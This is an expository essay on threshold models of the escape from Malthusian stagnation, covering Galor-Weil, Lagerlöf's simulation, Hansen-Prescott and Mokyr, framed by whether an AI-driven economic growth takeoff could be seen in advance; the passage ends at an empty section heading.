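# Threshold models of the growth takeoff, and whether an AI takeoff could be seen coming

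## Stagnation, takeoff and what "threshold" means

Threshold models of growth describe how economies left stagnation. In these models, some quantity builds up slowly for centuries, with little effect on living standards, until it reaches a value at which the economy begins to behave differently. Economists developed them to explain the Industrial Revolution and the fall in birth rates that followed. They matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because growth driven by machines that do people's work could accelerate following the same pattern, and the years just before the acceleration might then look ordinary in the national accounts.

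Technology advanced for thousands of years before most people gained anything lasting from it. The economist Oded Galor notes in *Unified Growth Theory* (2024) that world population grew about 400-fold between the beginnings of farming, some 12,000 years ago, and the start of the industrial era. Over the same period, stone tools gave way to the steam engine, but incomes hardly rose. Galor's *From Stagnation to Growth* (2004) draws on estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, which put average world income at around $450 per person per year in the first millennium and below $670 between 1000 and 1820 (in 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries). Income per person grew by about 0.05% a year before 1820, a rate at which it takes nearly 1,400 years to double. Growth rose to 0.53% a year in 1820-1870 and 1.3% in 1870-1913, and at the later rate income doubles in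 about 54 years. World income per person has risen fourteen-fold over the past two centuries.

A takeoff is a lasting rise in the growth rate of output per person. The definition includes "lasting" because pre-industrial societies sometimes grew richer for a century or more and then lost what they had gained. An AI takeoff must also raise growth well above the rate that advanced economies have had in recent decades.

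### How better technology became more people

The standard explanation of the long stagnation goes back to Thomas Malthus, who published it in 1798. It needs two assumptions. One is a fixed factor, an input whose supply no investment can expand; in a farming economy this is land. The other is that people who live better have more surviving children. Two economists at Brown University, Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, use a production function that, for a population without schooling, comes down to

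Y = L^α (A X)^(1−α)

where Y is total output, L is labour, A is the level of technology, X is the fixed amount of land, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Technology multiplies land: a better plough or a better seed works like extra acres. Dividing by L gives income per worker,

y = Y/L = (A X / L)^(1−α)

so income depends only on "effective land" per worker. Since X never changes, the growth rate of y is (1−α) times the difference between the growth rate of A and the growth rate of L. If population grows as fast as technology, the difference is zero and income stays where it was, however good the technology has become.

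*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) gives the simplest version of the household behavior that makes population keep pace so exactly with output. Parents spend a fixed share γ of their income on children, and each child costs ρ to raise, so the number of surviving children per adult is γy/ρ, where y is income. Each individual in the model has a single parent, so population is steady when γy/ρ = 1. Income then equals ρ/γ, which does not depend on technology. If someone invents a better plough, output per worker rises and adults raise more than one child each. The next generation has less land per head, and income falls until it reaches ρ/γ again. The only permanent effect is a larger population.

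If technology improves steadily, population must grow steadily too, so income settles just far enough above ρ/γ to pay for the extra children. That margin is about 1.6% of income at the average growth rate of world population before 1750, assuming 25-year generations. A Malthusian economy's living standard therefore depends on how fast its technology is improving, not on how advanced that technology is.

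Galor and Weil cite an estimate by the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci that this growth rate averaged 0.064% a year from AD 1 to 1750. Compounded over 1,749 years, that multiplies the population by 3.06. If income stayed constant, the formula above requires technology, A, to have tripled as well, with no change in what a typical person could consume. The tripling is inferred, since nobody measured technology in AD 1, and it depends on the assumption that income was flat and land was fixed.

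The usual productivity statistics would not have shown much either. Economists measure technology by total factor productivity (TFP), output per unit of combined inputs, which in this formula equals A^(1−α). If α is two-thirds, a tripling of A raises TFP by only 44%, or about 0.02% a year. Such slow growth might show up in estimates of English productivity, for example, if the data are good enough.

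World population growth sped up long before the takeoff. Maddison's estimates, as reported by Galor, put it at 0.02% a year in the first millennium, 0.1% in 1000-1500 and 0.27% in 1500-1820. This is a more than tenfold rise, during which income per person grew by 0.05% a year or less. Population is thus a latent variable, meaning a quantity that grows before the takeoff without raising income per person. Unused technology and basic knowledge may also be latent variables, but they are much harder to measure than population.

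China between 1500 and 1820 closely fits the Malthusian account. Its population rose from 103 million to 381 million and its share of the world's people from 23.5% to 36.6%, while income stayed at roughly $600 a head. The Black Death tests the account in the other direction, because it cut England's population from about 6 million to about 3.5 million in 1348-1349. Real wages tripled over the next 150 years, then fell back near their pre-plague level by the 1560s as population recovered. Malthus would predict the return, but the size of the rise is harder to explain. In the formula, a fall from 6 to 3.5 million can raise income per worker by a factor of at most 1.7, so either population went on falling or something besides the land-labour ratio affected wages.

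Ashraf and Galor tested the theory across countries for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They used the date a region took up farming as a stand-in for its later level of technology, reasoning that an early start gave societies a long lead. Better technology and better land went with markedly denser populations. Their effects on income per person were about a tenth as large as those on density, and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Income estimates for those years are scarce, which weakens any finding of "no effect", but the contrast between the two effects is still hard to explain without something like Malthus's mechanism.

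### Three regimes

Galor and Weil divide economic history into three regimes, by how income behaves and how population responds to it.

In the Malthusian regime, better technology eventually leads to a larger population, and income per person stays roughly constant. The post-Malthusian regime is an in-between phase in which technology improves fast enough to raise income per person, even though population growth still rises with income. In Western Europe, for example, total output grew by 0.3% a year in 1500-1700 and by 0.6% a year in 1700-1820. Population growth offset two-thirds of that in both periods, so income per person grew by only 0.1% and then 0.2% a year. In the United Kingdom, which grew fastest, output rose by 1.1% a year in 1700-1820 and population by 0.7%, which is about the same split.

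The modern growth regime combines sustained growth in income per person with low or falling population growth. In Western Europe, population growth was 40% as large as output growth in 1820-1870 and 20% as large in 1929-1990. The demographic transition, the shift from high to low death and birth rates, came between these two periods. During it, for the first time, people had fewer children as they grew richer. English fertility peaked in the 1870s and then dropped quickly, from 153.6 births a year per 1,000 women of childbearing age in 1871-1880 to 109.0 in 1901-1910.

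So two separate events need explaining. Faster technological progress ended the Malthusian regime, and the demographic transition ended the post-Malthusian one.

Even with two centuries of hindsight, the date of the takeoff depends on how much growth one requires before calling it a takeoff. Galor and Weil describe Europe's slow emergence from the Malthusian trap with figures that begin in 1500. Galor later dated Western Europe's takeoff to the beginning of the 19th century, when growth in income per person rose from 0.15% a year (1500-1820) to 0.95% (1820-1870). Both accounts use Maddison's estimates. Other regions took off much later. In Latin America, for example, growth in income per person rose from 0.11% a year in 1820-1870 to 1.81% in 1870-1913.

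### One model for the whole passage

Until the late 1990s, economists mostly had one set of models for stagnation and another for growth. A purely Malthusian model explains the centuries of stagnation well, but it predicts that stagnation never ends, because income always returns to ρ/γ. Models of modern growth don't explain the earlier stagnation. In Robert Solow's 1956 model, lasting growth comes from technological progress that the model does not explain. Later models, by Paul Romer and by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, attribute that progress to firms that pay for research in the hope of profit. Applied to the year 1000, all of these models wrongly predict that a better plough would make people permanently richer.

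Letting parents choose how many children to have does not make such a model produce stagnation. Galor explains that without a fixed factor such as land, a larger population does not lower output per worker, so population growth cannot cancel the gains. The model therefore needs land to produce stagnation, as well as something that later weakens the limit land imposes so that growth can begin.

Michael Kremer's 1993 model explains part of the takeoff. In it, a larger population produces more ideas, which moves the economy from near-stagnation into the post-Malthusian regime. But as Galor and Weil point out in *From Malthusian Stagnation to Modern Growth*, Kremer assumed that population growth rises with income when incomes are low and falls as income rises when they are high. The model therefore assumes the fall in fertility rather than explaining it.

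"Unified growth theory" is Galor's term for models that explain the whole transition from stagnation to sustained growth. His 2024 survey requires that technology, population and income per person all evolve from within the model. The model must also produce Malthusian stagnation, an escape from it through the economy's own workings, the start of a fertility decline, and then sustained growth. Galor uses this strict test to exclude some well-known models. One by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott fails because it takes the paths of technology and population as given, and one by Nils-Petter Lagerlöf fails because it relies on outside shocks.

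The test measures how much a model explains, not whether the explanation is right, so a model that takes technology as given may still be correct about why people started to use it. Galor's broader complaint is stronger. In *Engines of Growth and Inequality in the Wealth of Nations*, a paper on the 2025 Nobel prize awarded to Aghion, Howitt and the historian Joel Mokyr, Galor (2026) argues that theories of innovation-driven growth best suit economies that have already made the transition. A theory fitted only to the years after a change of regime can explain little about how the change happened.

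The hardest requirement for a unified model is that the economy must leave the Malthusian trap by itself. Malthusian stagnation is a stable equilibrium, so the economy returns to it after a disturbance such as a plague or a better plough, and should therefore never escape. Models resolve this difficulty in different ways, and the meaning of "threshold" differs accordingly.

### Four ideas that go by one name

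A vanishing equilibrium is a stable state of stagnation that ceases to exist once a slowly changing variable passes a threshold. A marble in a shallow dent on a tray behaves this way if the tray is slowly tilted. It rolls back after every nudge until the tilt is so steep that the dent no longer has a low point, and then it rolls away. Galor and Weil adopt this solution, with population as the slowly changing variable. A larger population speeds up technological progress, and once progress is fast enough, the Malthusian state no longer exists. Galor compares the process to a kettle, whose surface stays calm while the water heats and then boils. The comparison is good, but he does not pursue the fact that a thermometer would show the water nearing its boiling point, so whether the approach is hidden depends on what one measures.

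A profitability threshold is the point at which a known technology, or research itself, first becomes worth paying for. A café owner who knows about dishwashing machines may still wash by hand for years, until wages rise or machines get cheap enough. The owner then installs one within a week, though nothing new has been invented. The quantity to watch is the gap between cost and return. Crossing a profitability threshold can also make an equilibrium vanish. In Galor and Weil's model, the old state disappears because technology is changing fast enough that parents find it worthwhile to educate their children.

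In one kind of trap, an economy is in a poor but stable state, and only an outside shock can move it to a richer one. It is like a car with a wheel in a pothole, which settles back after gentle pushes but gets out for good after one hard shove. The trap need not weaken before the shock, so a long record of stagnation may not help predict when the shock will come. Galor rejects this account of the Industrial Revolution because British productivity rose gradually in the 18th and 19th centuries, whereas a shock should have produced a leap. But an economy pushed barely past its tipping point would also grow slowly at first, so gradual growth is evidence against a very large shock but not against one just large enough to push the economy past that point.

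Growth can accelerate steadily without a threshold if the economy grows faster as it gets larger and the same rule holds at every size. A savings account whose interest rate rises with its balance works this way. The balance grows slowly for decades and then very quickly, though the bank never changes its rules. Kremer's evidence points to this kind of growth, since he found that the growth rate of world population was proportional to its level through most of history. A chart of the balance alone could easily be mistaken for an escape from stable stagnation, but yearly records of the interest rate would show it rising from the start.

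## How a state of stagnation can disappear: the Galor-Weil model

In Galor and Weil's 2000 model, population growth gradually speeds up technological progress until schooling becomes worthwhile. Educated people then improve technology even faster, which further raises the return to schooling, and the economy can no longer settle into stagnation.

### What parents choose

People in the model live for two periods, childhood and adulthood. An adult has one unit of time to divide between work and raising children. Output comes from land and labour, as in a Malthusian model, except that workers produce more if they have more human capital (knowledge and skill). An adult's potential income, z, is what they would earn if they spent the whole unit of time working.

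Adults care about their own consumption and their children's total earnings. They must consume at least a subsistence amount, c̃, so a poor adult works just long enough to earn c̃ and spends the rest of the time on children. The share of time spent on children is 1 − c̃/z, where z is potential income, so it grows as z rises. Once z passes c̃/(1−γ), subsistence is no longer a constraint and the share stays at γ, the weight parents give to their children relative to their own consumption. Below that income, every gain in productivity goes into raising children, which is how Malthus's mechanism enters the model.

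Each child takes up a share τ of a parent's time even without any education. Educating the child takes a further share e. If S is the total share of time a parent spends on children, the number of children is

n = S / (τ + e)

Parents thus face a quantity-quality trade-off, in that more education for each child means fewer children.

In the model, a child's human capital, h(e, g), rises with education, e, and falls with g, the rate at which technology improves between one generation and the next. Galor and Weil took this idea from the economist Theodore Schultz's 1964 work on traditional farming. Where methods have stayed the same for generations, children can learn everything useful by watching their parents, and school adds little. If a new kind of seed arrives every few years, the parents' knowledge goes out of date, and children benefit from being able to read the instructions and work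 out why a crop failed. Education therefore reduces the human capital lost to technological change. Workers still produce more after an improvement, because Galor and Weil assume that the better technology more than makes up for the lost skill.

These assumptions are enough to derive the threshold. Parents want the total skill of their children, n × h, to be as large as possible. Substituting for n gives

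n × h = S × h(e, g) / (τ + e)

Income affects only S, which multiplies everything, so the best level of education, e, depends only on g. When a parent below the subsistence limit becomes richer, they have more children but don't educate each child more.

A parent who now provides no education will start to do so if the first bit of it raises a child's skill by a larger proportion than it raises the child's cost. With hₑ for the extra human capital from a small increase in education, the condition is

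hₑ(0, g) / h(0, g) > 1/τ

Faster progress lowers the skill of an uneducated child and makes education more useful, so the left-hand side rises with g. Galor and Weil assume that this side is below 1/τ when there is no technological progress, and their other assumptions ensure that it exceeds 1/τ when progress is fast enough. The two sides are therefore equal at exactly one rate, ĝ. Parents choose no education for their children when g is at or below ĝ, and increasingly more as g rises above it.

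Lagerlöf (2005), in *The Galor-Weil Model Revisited*, gave the function h a specific form and numerical values to simulate the model. In his version, raising a child without education takes 15% of a parent's time, so spending another 5% on education increases the time per child by a third. If technology improves by 5% in a generation, his formula implies that this education raises the child's human capital by only 8%, and parents do better by having more children. If technology improves by 200%, the same education raises human capital by 35%, just enough to make up for the extra time.

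### From one steady state to two, and back to one

The rate of technological progress, g(e, L), in turn rises with the education of the working generation, e, and the size of the population, L. It is above zero even when nobody has any education. A steady state is a pair of values, e and g, such that progress at rate g leads parents to choose e, and a generation with education e produces progress at rate g. Galor and Weil first look for such pairs with population held constant, and then let it grow.

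With a small population, stagnation is the only steady state. Technological progress is too slow for any parent to want to educate their children. If one generation did receive some education, progress would speed up a little, but not enough for the next generation to receive as much, and education would fall back to zero.

With a moderate population, the economy has two stable states. Stagnation remains one of them, because an uneducated population still produces progress slower than ĝ. In the other, a well-educated population now produces progress fast enough to justify educating its children equally well. A tipping level of education separates the two states. A generation above it gives its children more schooling than it had, while one below it gives them less.

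With a large population, progress exceeds ĝ even if nobody is educated, so parents start to educate their children. Zero education is then no longer a steady state, and only the state with high education and fast progress remains.

Stagnation is thus possible only as long as

g(0, L) ≤ ĝ

and the threshold is the population at which the two sides are equal. Galor and Weil call the Malthusian state a "pseudo steady state" that "vanishes endogenously". It is "pseudo" because population and the rate of progress keep creeping up, so nothing is completely at rest, although a few generations taken together would show hardly any change. It vanishes "endogenously" because the creeping itself removes it, without any event from outside the economy.

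In the middle phase, the economy could sustain growth but does not, because it started in stagnation. A large enough shock to education or technology could move it into sustained growth before the state of stagnation disappears. Galor and Weil mention this possibility but do not pursue it, so in their account the economy stays stagnant until that state disappears.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose technology improves by g% per generation, and parents choose education e = √(g − 4) when g is above 4 and none otherwise, so the threshold ĝ is 4%. Suppose also that g = a + 2e, where a is the progress an uneducated population makes. Population growth slowly raises a.

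In a steady state with some education, both equations hold, so e² = a + 2e − 4. The solutions are e = 1 + √(a − 3) and e = 1 − √(a − 3). If a is below 3, neither solution exists and only zero education is stable. If a is between 3 and 4, the larger solution is a stable state with high education and the smaller one is the tipping level. If a is above 4, the smaller solution is negative, which is impossible for education, and the stagnant state no longer exists.

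| Progress without education, a (% per generation) | Stable levels of education | Education above which the economy escapes stagnation | Progress in each stable state (% per generation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | no escape | 2.5 |
| 3.5 | 0 and 1.71 | 0.29 | 3.5 and 6.9 |
| 3.9 | 0 and 1.95 | 0.05 | 3.9 and 7.8 |
| 4.1 | 2.05 | stagnation is gone | 8.2 |

As a approaches 4, the economy needs a smaller and smaller shock to escape stagnation, but education stays at exactly zero. School records would therefore show no warning sign, though a good measure of technology would show progress rising gradually from 2.5% to 4%.

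Suppose a then reaches 4.1 and stays there. Education starts at zero and rises over successive generations to 0.32, 0.86, 1.35, 1.67 and 1.86, approaching about 2.05. Progress rises from 4.1% to 4.7%, 5.8%, 6.8% and 7.4% per generation, approaching 8.2%. The increase in a from 4.0 to 4.1 thus doubles the long-run rate of progress. The doubling takes more than a century if a generation lasts 25 years, so a vanishing equilibrium can produce a slow takeoff as well as a fast one.

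The takeoff is also hard to reverse. If a plague cut the population and brought a back to 3.5, where the economy had earlier stagnated, education would fall only to 1.71. Stagnation would return only if a fell below 3.

### Why population growth rises and then falls

Education rises steadily after the threshold, but population growth can rise or fall. Faster progress raises potential income, which frees more time for children and increases S. Faster progress also raises e, so each child takes more time. The number of children, S/(τ + e), rises only if S grows by a larger proportion than τ + e.

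At first the gain in time is larger, so family size and education both rise. This is the post-Malthusian regime. Once potential income passes c̃/(1−γ), S stays at γ. Further progress then raises only each child's education, and the number of children falls. In this model, fertility falls because technology is changing quickly, while a rise in income alone would leave it unchanged.

With Lagerlöf's numbers, parents who spend 15% of their time on uneducated children have one child each, which keeps the population constant because every child in the model has a single parent. A rise of about 10% in potential income is enough to raise the time they spend on children to its limit of 22.5%, which allows 1.5 children per adult if none is educated. When education takes another 7.5% of a parent's time per child, parents are back to one child each.

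In the model, measured income per person stays flat through the whole post-Malthusian regime, even though rising income is part of what defines that regime. As long as subsistence is a constraint, adults earn exactly c̃ and spend the rest of their time at home, where what they do isn't counted as output. Galor and Weil acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to their assumption that parents do all the teaching themselves. If families paid for schools instead, they explain, measured income would rise. Taken literally, though, the model implies that education can spread and stagnation can become impossible before income per person starts to rise.

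The model determines only that population growth in the modern growth regime is lower than at its peak. If population becomes constant, education and the rate of progress also become constant, but if population keeps growing, progress keeps speeding up.

### Models in which the economy needs a push

Ten years earlier, two papers had used human capital to explain why some economies stay poor. In *Threshold Externalities in Economic Development*, Azariadis and Drazen (1990) asked why countries with access to similar technologies do not end up equally rich. In their model, the social return to building human capital increases with scale. This creates several stable states, so an economy can stay in a poor one even though a richer one is available.

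Becker, Murphy and Tamura (1990), in *Human Capital, Fertility, and Economic Growth*, added the choice of family size. They assumed that the return to acquiring human capital rises as people have more of it, at least up to a point, much as advanced mathematics is easier to learn after the basics. They also assumed that parents with many children give less weight to each child's future. Under these assumptions, two situations sustain themselves. In a society with little human capital, people's time is worth little, families are large and the return to teaching is low, so parents invest nothing in it. In a society with plenty of human capital, time is worth more, families are small and the return is high.

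A threshold stock of human capital separates the undeveloped state from the developed one. An undeveloped economy stays undeveloped unless a shock carries it over that threshold or better technology makes investment worthwhile even for people who start with no human capital. A temporary shock can be enough if human capital passes the threshold before the shock ends. A war that destroys enough human capital can push a developed economy back below the threshold. Becker and colleagues concluded that history and luck are critical to which countries grow.

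This is close to the middle phase of Galor and Weil's model, which also has two stable states with a tipping level between them. In Becker and colleagues' model, the poor state can also disappear, when better technology makes the first investment worthwhile. But they leave the change in technology to chance, so a poor country may stay poor for ever. Galor and Weil derive it from population growth during the stagnation, which means that the stagnation gets closer to ending with every century.

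Galor objects that if a shock moved an economy from the poor state to the rich one, fertility should fall from the start while income rises. But in many countries, population growth increased before it declined, and income had been rising for some time before fertility fell. He adds that the poor state in Becker and colleagues' model is not really Malthusian, because population there keeps growing quickly even without technological change.

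The objection about timing is weaker than it looks. Becker and colleagues show that fertility can rise with income in a society with little human capital, if food, clothing and housing make up most of the cost of a child. Families in a country leaving the poor state could then grow larger before they shrink. The objection about the poor state is stronger, because their model leaves out land, which would pull income back down after every improvement.

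### What a simulation reproduced

Galor and Weil worked with general functions and with diagrams that hold population constant. They prove that the parts of their model are consistent with one another, but they leave open whether reasonable parameter values would produce anything like the historical record. In a 2006 journal article, Lagerlöf answered this question by simulating the full model, with population, technology, the rate of progress and education changing together.

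Each period in the simulation lasts 20 years. Labour's share of output is 60%, and children without education take up 15% of a parent's time, close to an estimate of what Americans spent on their children in 1992. Lagerlöf made progress proportional to population up to a ceiling, beyond which more people don't increase it. He chose the remaining values so that the modern economy would have income growth of 2.4% a year, constant population and education spending of 7.5% of output.

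The simulated economy goes through all three regimes. Technology and population first accelerate together, then population growth declines while technology settles at its modern growth rate. Income per worker grows slowly long after technology has begun to speed up, because the growing population absorbs much of the gain. The most impressive result is the rise and fall of population growth, since Lagerlöf set it to zero at the start and at the end but did not impose the increase in between. The final growth rate of income does not test the model, because he chose the parameter values to produce it.

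Lagerlöf started population at 5% of its threshold level, which gives about 30 generations, or 600 years, of stagnation. The date of the takeoff depends on this choice, so it isn't a prediction. A lower starting level would have prolonged the stagnation without changing the shape of what followed. The simulation shows what happens around a threshold, but it can't be used to work out from historical data how far away the threshold was.

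It also produced population swings, which Galor and Weil had not discussed. They continue throughout the Malthusian regime and are so large that Lagerlöf averaged most of his graphs over a century. When the population is large, adults must work nearly all the time to survive, so they have few children. The next generation is small and has plenty of land, so it has large families, and the cycle starts again. The swings die out in the modern growth regime. Lagerlöf points out that European population growth also fluctuated widely before it became steadier, though he does not claim that the Black Death was such a cycle.

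The cycles depend heavily on how much of a parent's time children take up. If they take up about 28%, the cycles almost disappear and most other results stay the same, but that share is nearly twice the American estimate. If they take up less than about 13.5%, which is only slightly below what Lagerlöf assumed, the population eventually dies out, so the model should not be trusted on short-run population movements. Letting adults live longer doesn't remove the cycles, and it flattens the rise in population growth that the model was meant to explain.

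With the functions Lagerlöf chose, the simulation lacks the middle phase, in which the economy has two stable states at the same population. As population passes the threshold, the steady level of education rises from zero in proportion to the excess, so the new state at first differs very little from stagnation. Lagerlöf notes that slightly different functions would bring back the middle phase and probably make the transition much faster. The historical pattern he reproduced therefore doesn't show that the real economy ever had two stable states, and the speed of the takeoff depends on details of the functions that nobody has measured.

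The other is how fast technology is improving at the threshold. Lagerlöf's formulas and targets imply that this rate, ĝ, is about 96% per generation, or 3.4% a year, up from about 5% per generation, or 0.23% a year, at the start of the simulation. (These figures refer to A, the technology that multiplies land; productivity grows more slowly.) Progress per generation thus becomes about 20 times faster while education is still zero. Population can grow by at most 50% per generation, so technology starts growing faster than population before any parent invests in education. Galor and Weil had ruled this out by assuming that ĝ is below the fastest possible population growth. With these numbers, an observer who could measure technology would have seen the economy change long before it reached the threshold.

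### How secure the premises are

Galor describes the transition from stagnation to growth as an inevitable result of the interaction between population and technology, but it is inevitable only if a large enough population can push progress past ĝ without any education. Lagerlöf had to assume this explicitly by setting a high enough ceiling on the effect of population. If his ceiling were 40% lower and nothing else changed, the simulated economy would stagnate forever. The general argument gives no reason why the real ceiling should have been high enough.

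The model's explanation of the takeoff therefore depends heavily on the effect of population on technological progress. Galor and Weil justify this effect by saying that more people have more ideas, create a larger market for them and spread them faster. Kremer's long-run population data support the link for the period before the demographic transition, but Galor accepts that its role in the modern era is controversial. The economist Charles Jones has argued that the long-run growth rate of technology depends on the growth rate of the population, not its size. Galor and Weil point out that this would give their modern regime a stable rate of growth. But if it also held before the takeoff, a large population would not innovate faster than a small one growing at the same rate, and a slow increase in population would no longer be enough to end stagnation.

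Galor and Weil also consider a version of the model in which the return to schooling depends on the level of technology instead of its rate of change. The takeoff would then come eventually even without population growth, because technology keeps accumulating. They prefer their original version because the alternative requires new technology to have favoured skilled workers throughout history, and some of the new technology in the Industrial Revolution favoured unskilled workers. Both versions produce a long stagnation followed by a takeoff, so one cannot tell from the shape of the income record which variable was approaching a threshold.

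Galor and Weil's preferred version depends on technological change itself raising the return to schooling. The best evidence they cite comes from India's green revolution, when high-yielding seeds spread through the countryside. Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig found that the new technology raised the return to schooling and led more children to enroll. This supports the direction of the effect, but Indian farmers faced new seeds within a few years, whereas technology before 1750 improved by perhaps 2% in a generation. Parents in the model decide based on the change they expect during their child's life, and it's doubtful that anyone could have noticed such slow change. The evidence also doesn't show how large ĝ is. If ĝ is far above pre-industrial rates of progress, as in Lagerlöf's simulation, something other than schooling must account for most of the acceleration before the threshold.

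The model also describes a single closed economy, and it is unclear which economy that should be. If each country is a separate economy, China should have crossed the threshold well before Britain because its population was much larger. If the whole world is one economy, the model may explain why a takeoff happened but not why it happened in Britain. Galor and Weil allow for differences in culture and policy, which can make one country innovate faster than another of the same size. They also suggest that grain from the Americas, and emigration to them, relieved Europe's shortage of land just as incomes began to rise, which gave it time to escape stagnation. That is plausible, but it means that Europe's supply of land, which the model treats as fixed, was not fixed during the takeoff.

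Galor and Weil concede that their model does not fully apply to today's developing countries. These countries can import technology, so their progress does not depend on the size of their own population. Imported medicine has also changed the relationship between income and population, and some countries poorer than 19th-century Europe have had population growth far above anything Europe experienced. *Catching Up and Falling Behind* (Stokey, 2012) models a country that imports technology and builds up human capital at home. Depending on its policies and starting point, the country either keeps pace with the world's leading economies or stagnates at a minimal level of technology, however far the leaders advance. A change of policy can start very rapid growth. Such a country could therefore stagnate indefinitely without coming any closer to a takeoff, and then grow quickly for reasons that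 could not be found in its own history of population and technology.

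## Technologies and research that wait until they pay

In Galor and Weil's model, the economy leaves stagnation when technology changes fast enough for parents to find schooling worthwhile. Other models have a profitability threshold, and firms' decisions, rather than parents', determine when the economy crosses it.

### A factory that nobody builds

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, describe an economy with one good and two ways of making it. (The journal version followed in 2002.) The "Malthus" technology uses land, labour and capital, as a family farm does. The "Solow" technology uses only labour and capital, as a factory does, and its output is

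Y = A K^θ N^(1−θ)

where K is capital, N is labour, θ is capital's share of the cost and A is the factory's productivity. Productivity grows at a constant rate in each technology, and the model takes both rates as given.

A factory owner pays a wage w for each worker and a rental r for each unit of capital. The cheapest way to produce is to spend a share θ of the budget on capital and the rest on labour. A budget of 1 then pays for θ/r units of capital and (1−θ)/w workers, who together produce A (θ/r)^θ ((1−θ)/w)^(1−θ). If the good sells at a price of 1, the owner makes a profit only when this output is greater than 1, which means

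A > (r/θ)^θ (w/(1−θ))^(1−θ)

The right-hand side is the break-even productivity. It comes from an ordinary cost comparison, similar to the one a firm would make when deciding whether to replace staff with an AI system.

The threshold is sharp because a factory's cost per unit is the same at every scale. If one factory would lose money, so would all of them, and nobody builds any. Some farming, by contrast, is always profitable, even in a modern economy. The first few workers on empty land produce a lot, and landowners accept whatever rent they can get because the land has no other use.

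In the Malthusian regime wages are flat, and so is the rental rate of capital, because capital grows in step with output. The break-even productivity therefore stays constant while the factory's productivity keeps rising, so the switch must eventually come.

Suppose factory productivity starts at one-twentieth of break-even and grows by 1% a year. Reaching break-even takes ln 20 / ln 1.01, or about 300 years. Productivity is at 22% of break-even after 150 years and at 71% with 35 years to go, and there are still no factories. Since nobody uses the technology, its productivity has no effect on output, wages or rents. An economy 300 years from the switch would have the same wage, interest rate and growth rate as one that will switch next year.

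The price of land is a partial exception. Buyers in the model foresee that factories will eventually draw workers off the farms and push rents down, so land starts to lose value relative to output before the first factory opens. The warning is short because, with Hansen and Prescott's numbers, rents more than three generations away make up only about a tenth of the price. Real buyers would also have had to know how good the unused technology was, which is what an observer would be trying to learn from the price.

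This economy has only one equilibrium, so it is not in the kind of trap that Becker and colleagues described. Farming is the best use of its labour and capital until factories become profitable. A government that built factories a century early would have lost money on them, and the economy would have gone back to farming once the subsidies stopped.

### How quickly the economy changes

Hansen and Prescott divide time into 35-year periods. Labour receives 60% of output both on farms and in factories, and on farms land receives 30% and capital 10%. Farm productivity grows 3.2% per period, or about 0.09% a year, which is just enough to support the 0.3% annual population growth they found for the years before 1800. Factory productivity grows 51.8% per period, or 1.2% a year. They chose this rate so that income per person would eventually grow as fast as it did in industrial countries after the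 Second World War.

In the simulation, output per worker is constant until factories become profitable. Three periods (about 105 years) later, farms employ less than 1% of labour and capital. Population growth speeds up until population doubles every 35 years, then slows. Hansen and Prescott assumed this rise and fall in population growth, based on historical data, and say their theory does not explain it.

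Growth rises gradually after the threshold. *On the Transition to Sustained Growth* (Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke, 2025) leaves out capital and derives a formula for growth after the switch. If land receives 30% of farm output, factory productivity grows by 2% a year and income was flat before the switch, the formula gives growth of 0.14% a year when a tenth of workers have left farming and 0.8% when half have. But with these numbers, half the workers would leave within about ten years, so the switch would show up in growth figures soon after it happened.

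Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke use the same model to date the switch in hindsight. In the model, once factories open, the share of workers on farms falls at a constant percentage rate. They measure that rate in recent decades and extend it backwards to the year in which everyone would have farmed. They get 1812 for the United Kingdom, 1875 for the United States and 1965 for India. They use no income data to find these dates, yet British and American income growth was higher, and rising, after them. The dates should not be taken literally, since many people in Britain already worked in mills and workshops by 1812. The method also needs data from after the switch, because until then the share of workers on farms in the model stays at 100%.

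### What moves the threshold

Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke also derive the length of the wait. In words, it is

years to the switch = ln(break-even productivity / current productivity) / (growth of factory productivity − growth of farm income per person)

If farm income per person stays flat, the wait in the example above is again 300 years. If it grew by 0.5% a year, the wait would be 600 years, and if it grew by 1%, the switch would never happen. The transition that Hansen and Prescott call inevitable is so only because farmers stay poor. A society that kept its population down and shared the gains from better farming would raise the wage that factories had to match.

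The Black Death shows roughly how large this effect could be. Hansen and Prescott report that English real wages were more than 50% above normal between 1410 and 1510. Labour makes up 60% of a factory's costs, so a 50% rise in wages raises the break-even productivity by about 28% if the rental rate of capital does not change. Productivity growing at 1% a year would take 24 years to rise that much. The delay lasts only as long as wages stay high, so a plague in the 14th century would not have affected a switch around 1800.

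The economic historian Robert Allen argues almost the opposite about wages, that high pay in Britain made labour-saving machines worth inventing. The two arguments are compatible because high wages make every method that uses labour more expensive, but also favour machines that need less labour than the method they replace. Hansen and Prescott give farms and factories the same labour share, so their model leaves out the effect Allen describes.

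Policy can also move the threshold. Guilds, monopolies or taxes that make factories less productive postpone the switch, and they prevent it if they keep productivity from rising. Hansen and Prescott suggest that this may be why England industrialised before China, even though China may have had a larger stock of usable knowledge.

### Who improves a technology that nobody uses?

Galor's objection that this model takes technological progress as given is fair if the question is why technology improved. But Hansen and Prescott show that a takeoff needs no change in people's preferences, in policy or in the pace of invention at the time it happens. Historians therefore don't have to find something that changed around 1800 to explain why growth began then.

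The assumed rate of progress is harder to defend than the assumption that there was progress. Hansen and Prescott take the 1.2% a year from industrial economies and apply it to the centuries before factories existed. At that rate, factory productivity a thousand years before the switch would have been about 1/150,000 of break-even. Much of the improvement in real factories comes from running them, as engineers find out what breaks and fix it, and an unused technology can't improve this way. The knowledge that a future inventor would draw on can still improve while the technology goes unused.

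The economic historian Joel Mokyr divides useful knowledge into propositional knowledge, which is about how nature works and therefore why techniques work, and prescriptive knowledge, which is about how to do things. An addition to the first is a discovery, and an addition to the second is an invention. Bakers raised bread with yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. Mokyr argues that early techniques like this, which people used without knowing why they worked, seldom led to steady improvement. Without that knowledge, people can only vary a technique by trial and error, and most variations fail.

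An explanation can also come long before the technique that uses it. Experiments in the 1640s showed that air has weight, but Thomas Newcomen's engine, which used air pressure to pump water out of mines, dates from 1712. Discoveries can thus accumulate for generations without raising output, and Mokyr looks to the science of the 17th century and the Enlightenment of the 18th to explain the timing of the Industrial Revolution.

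### When research starts to pay

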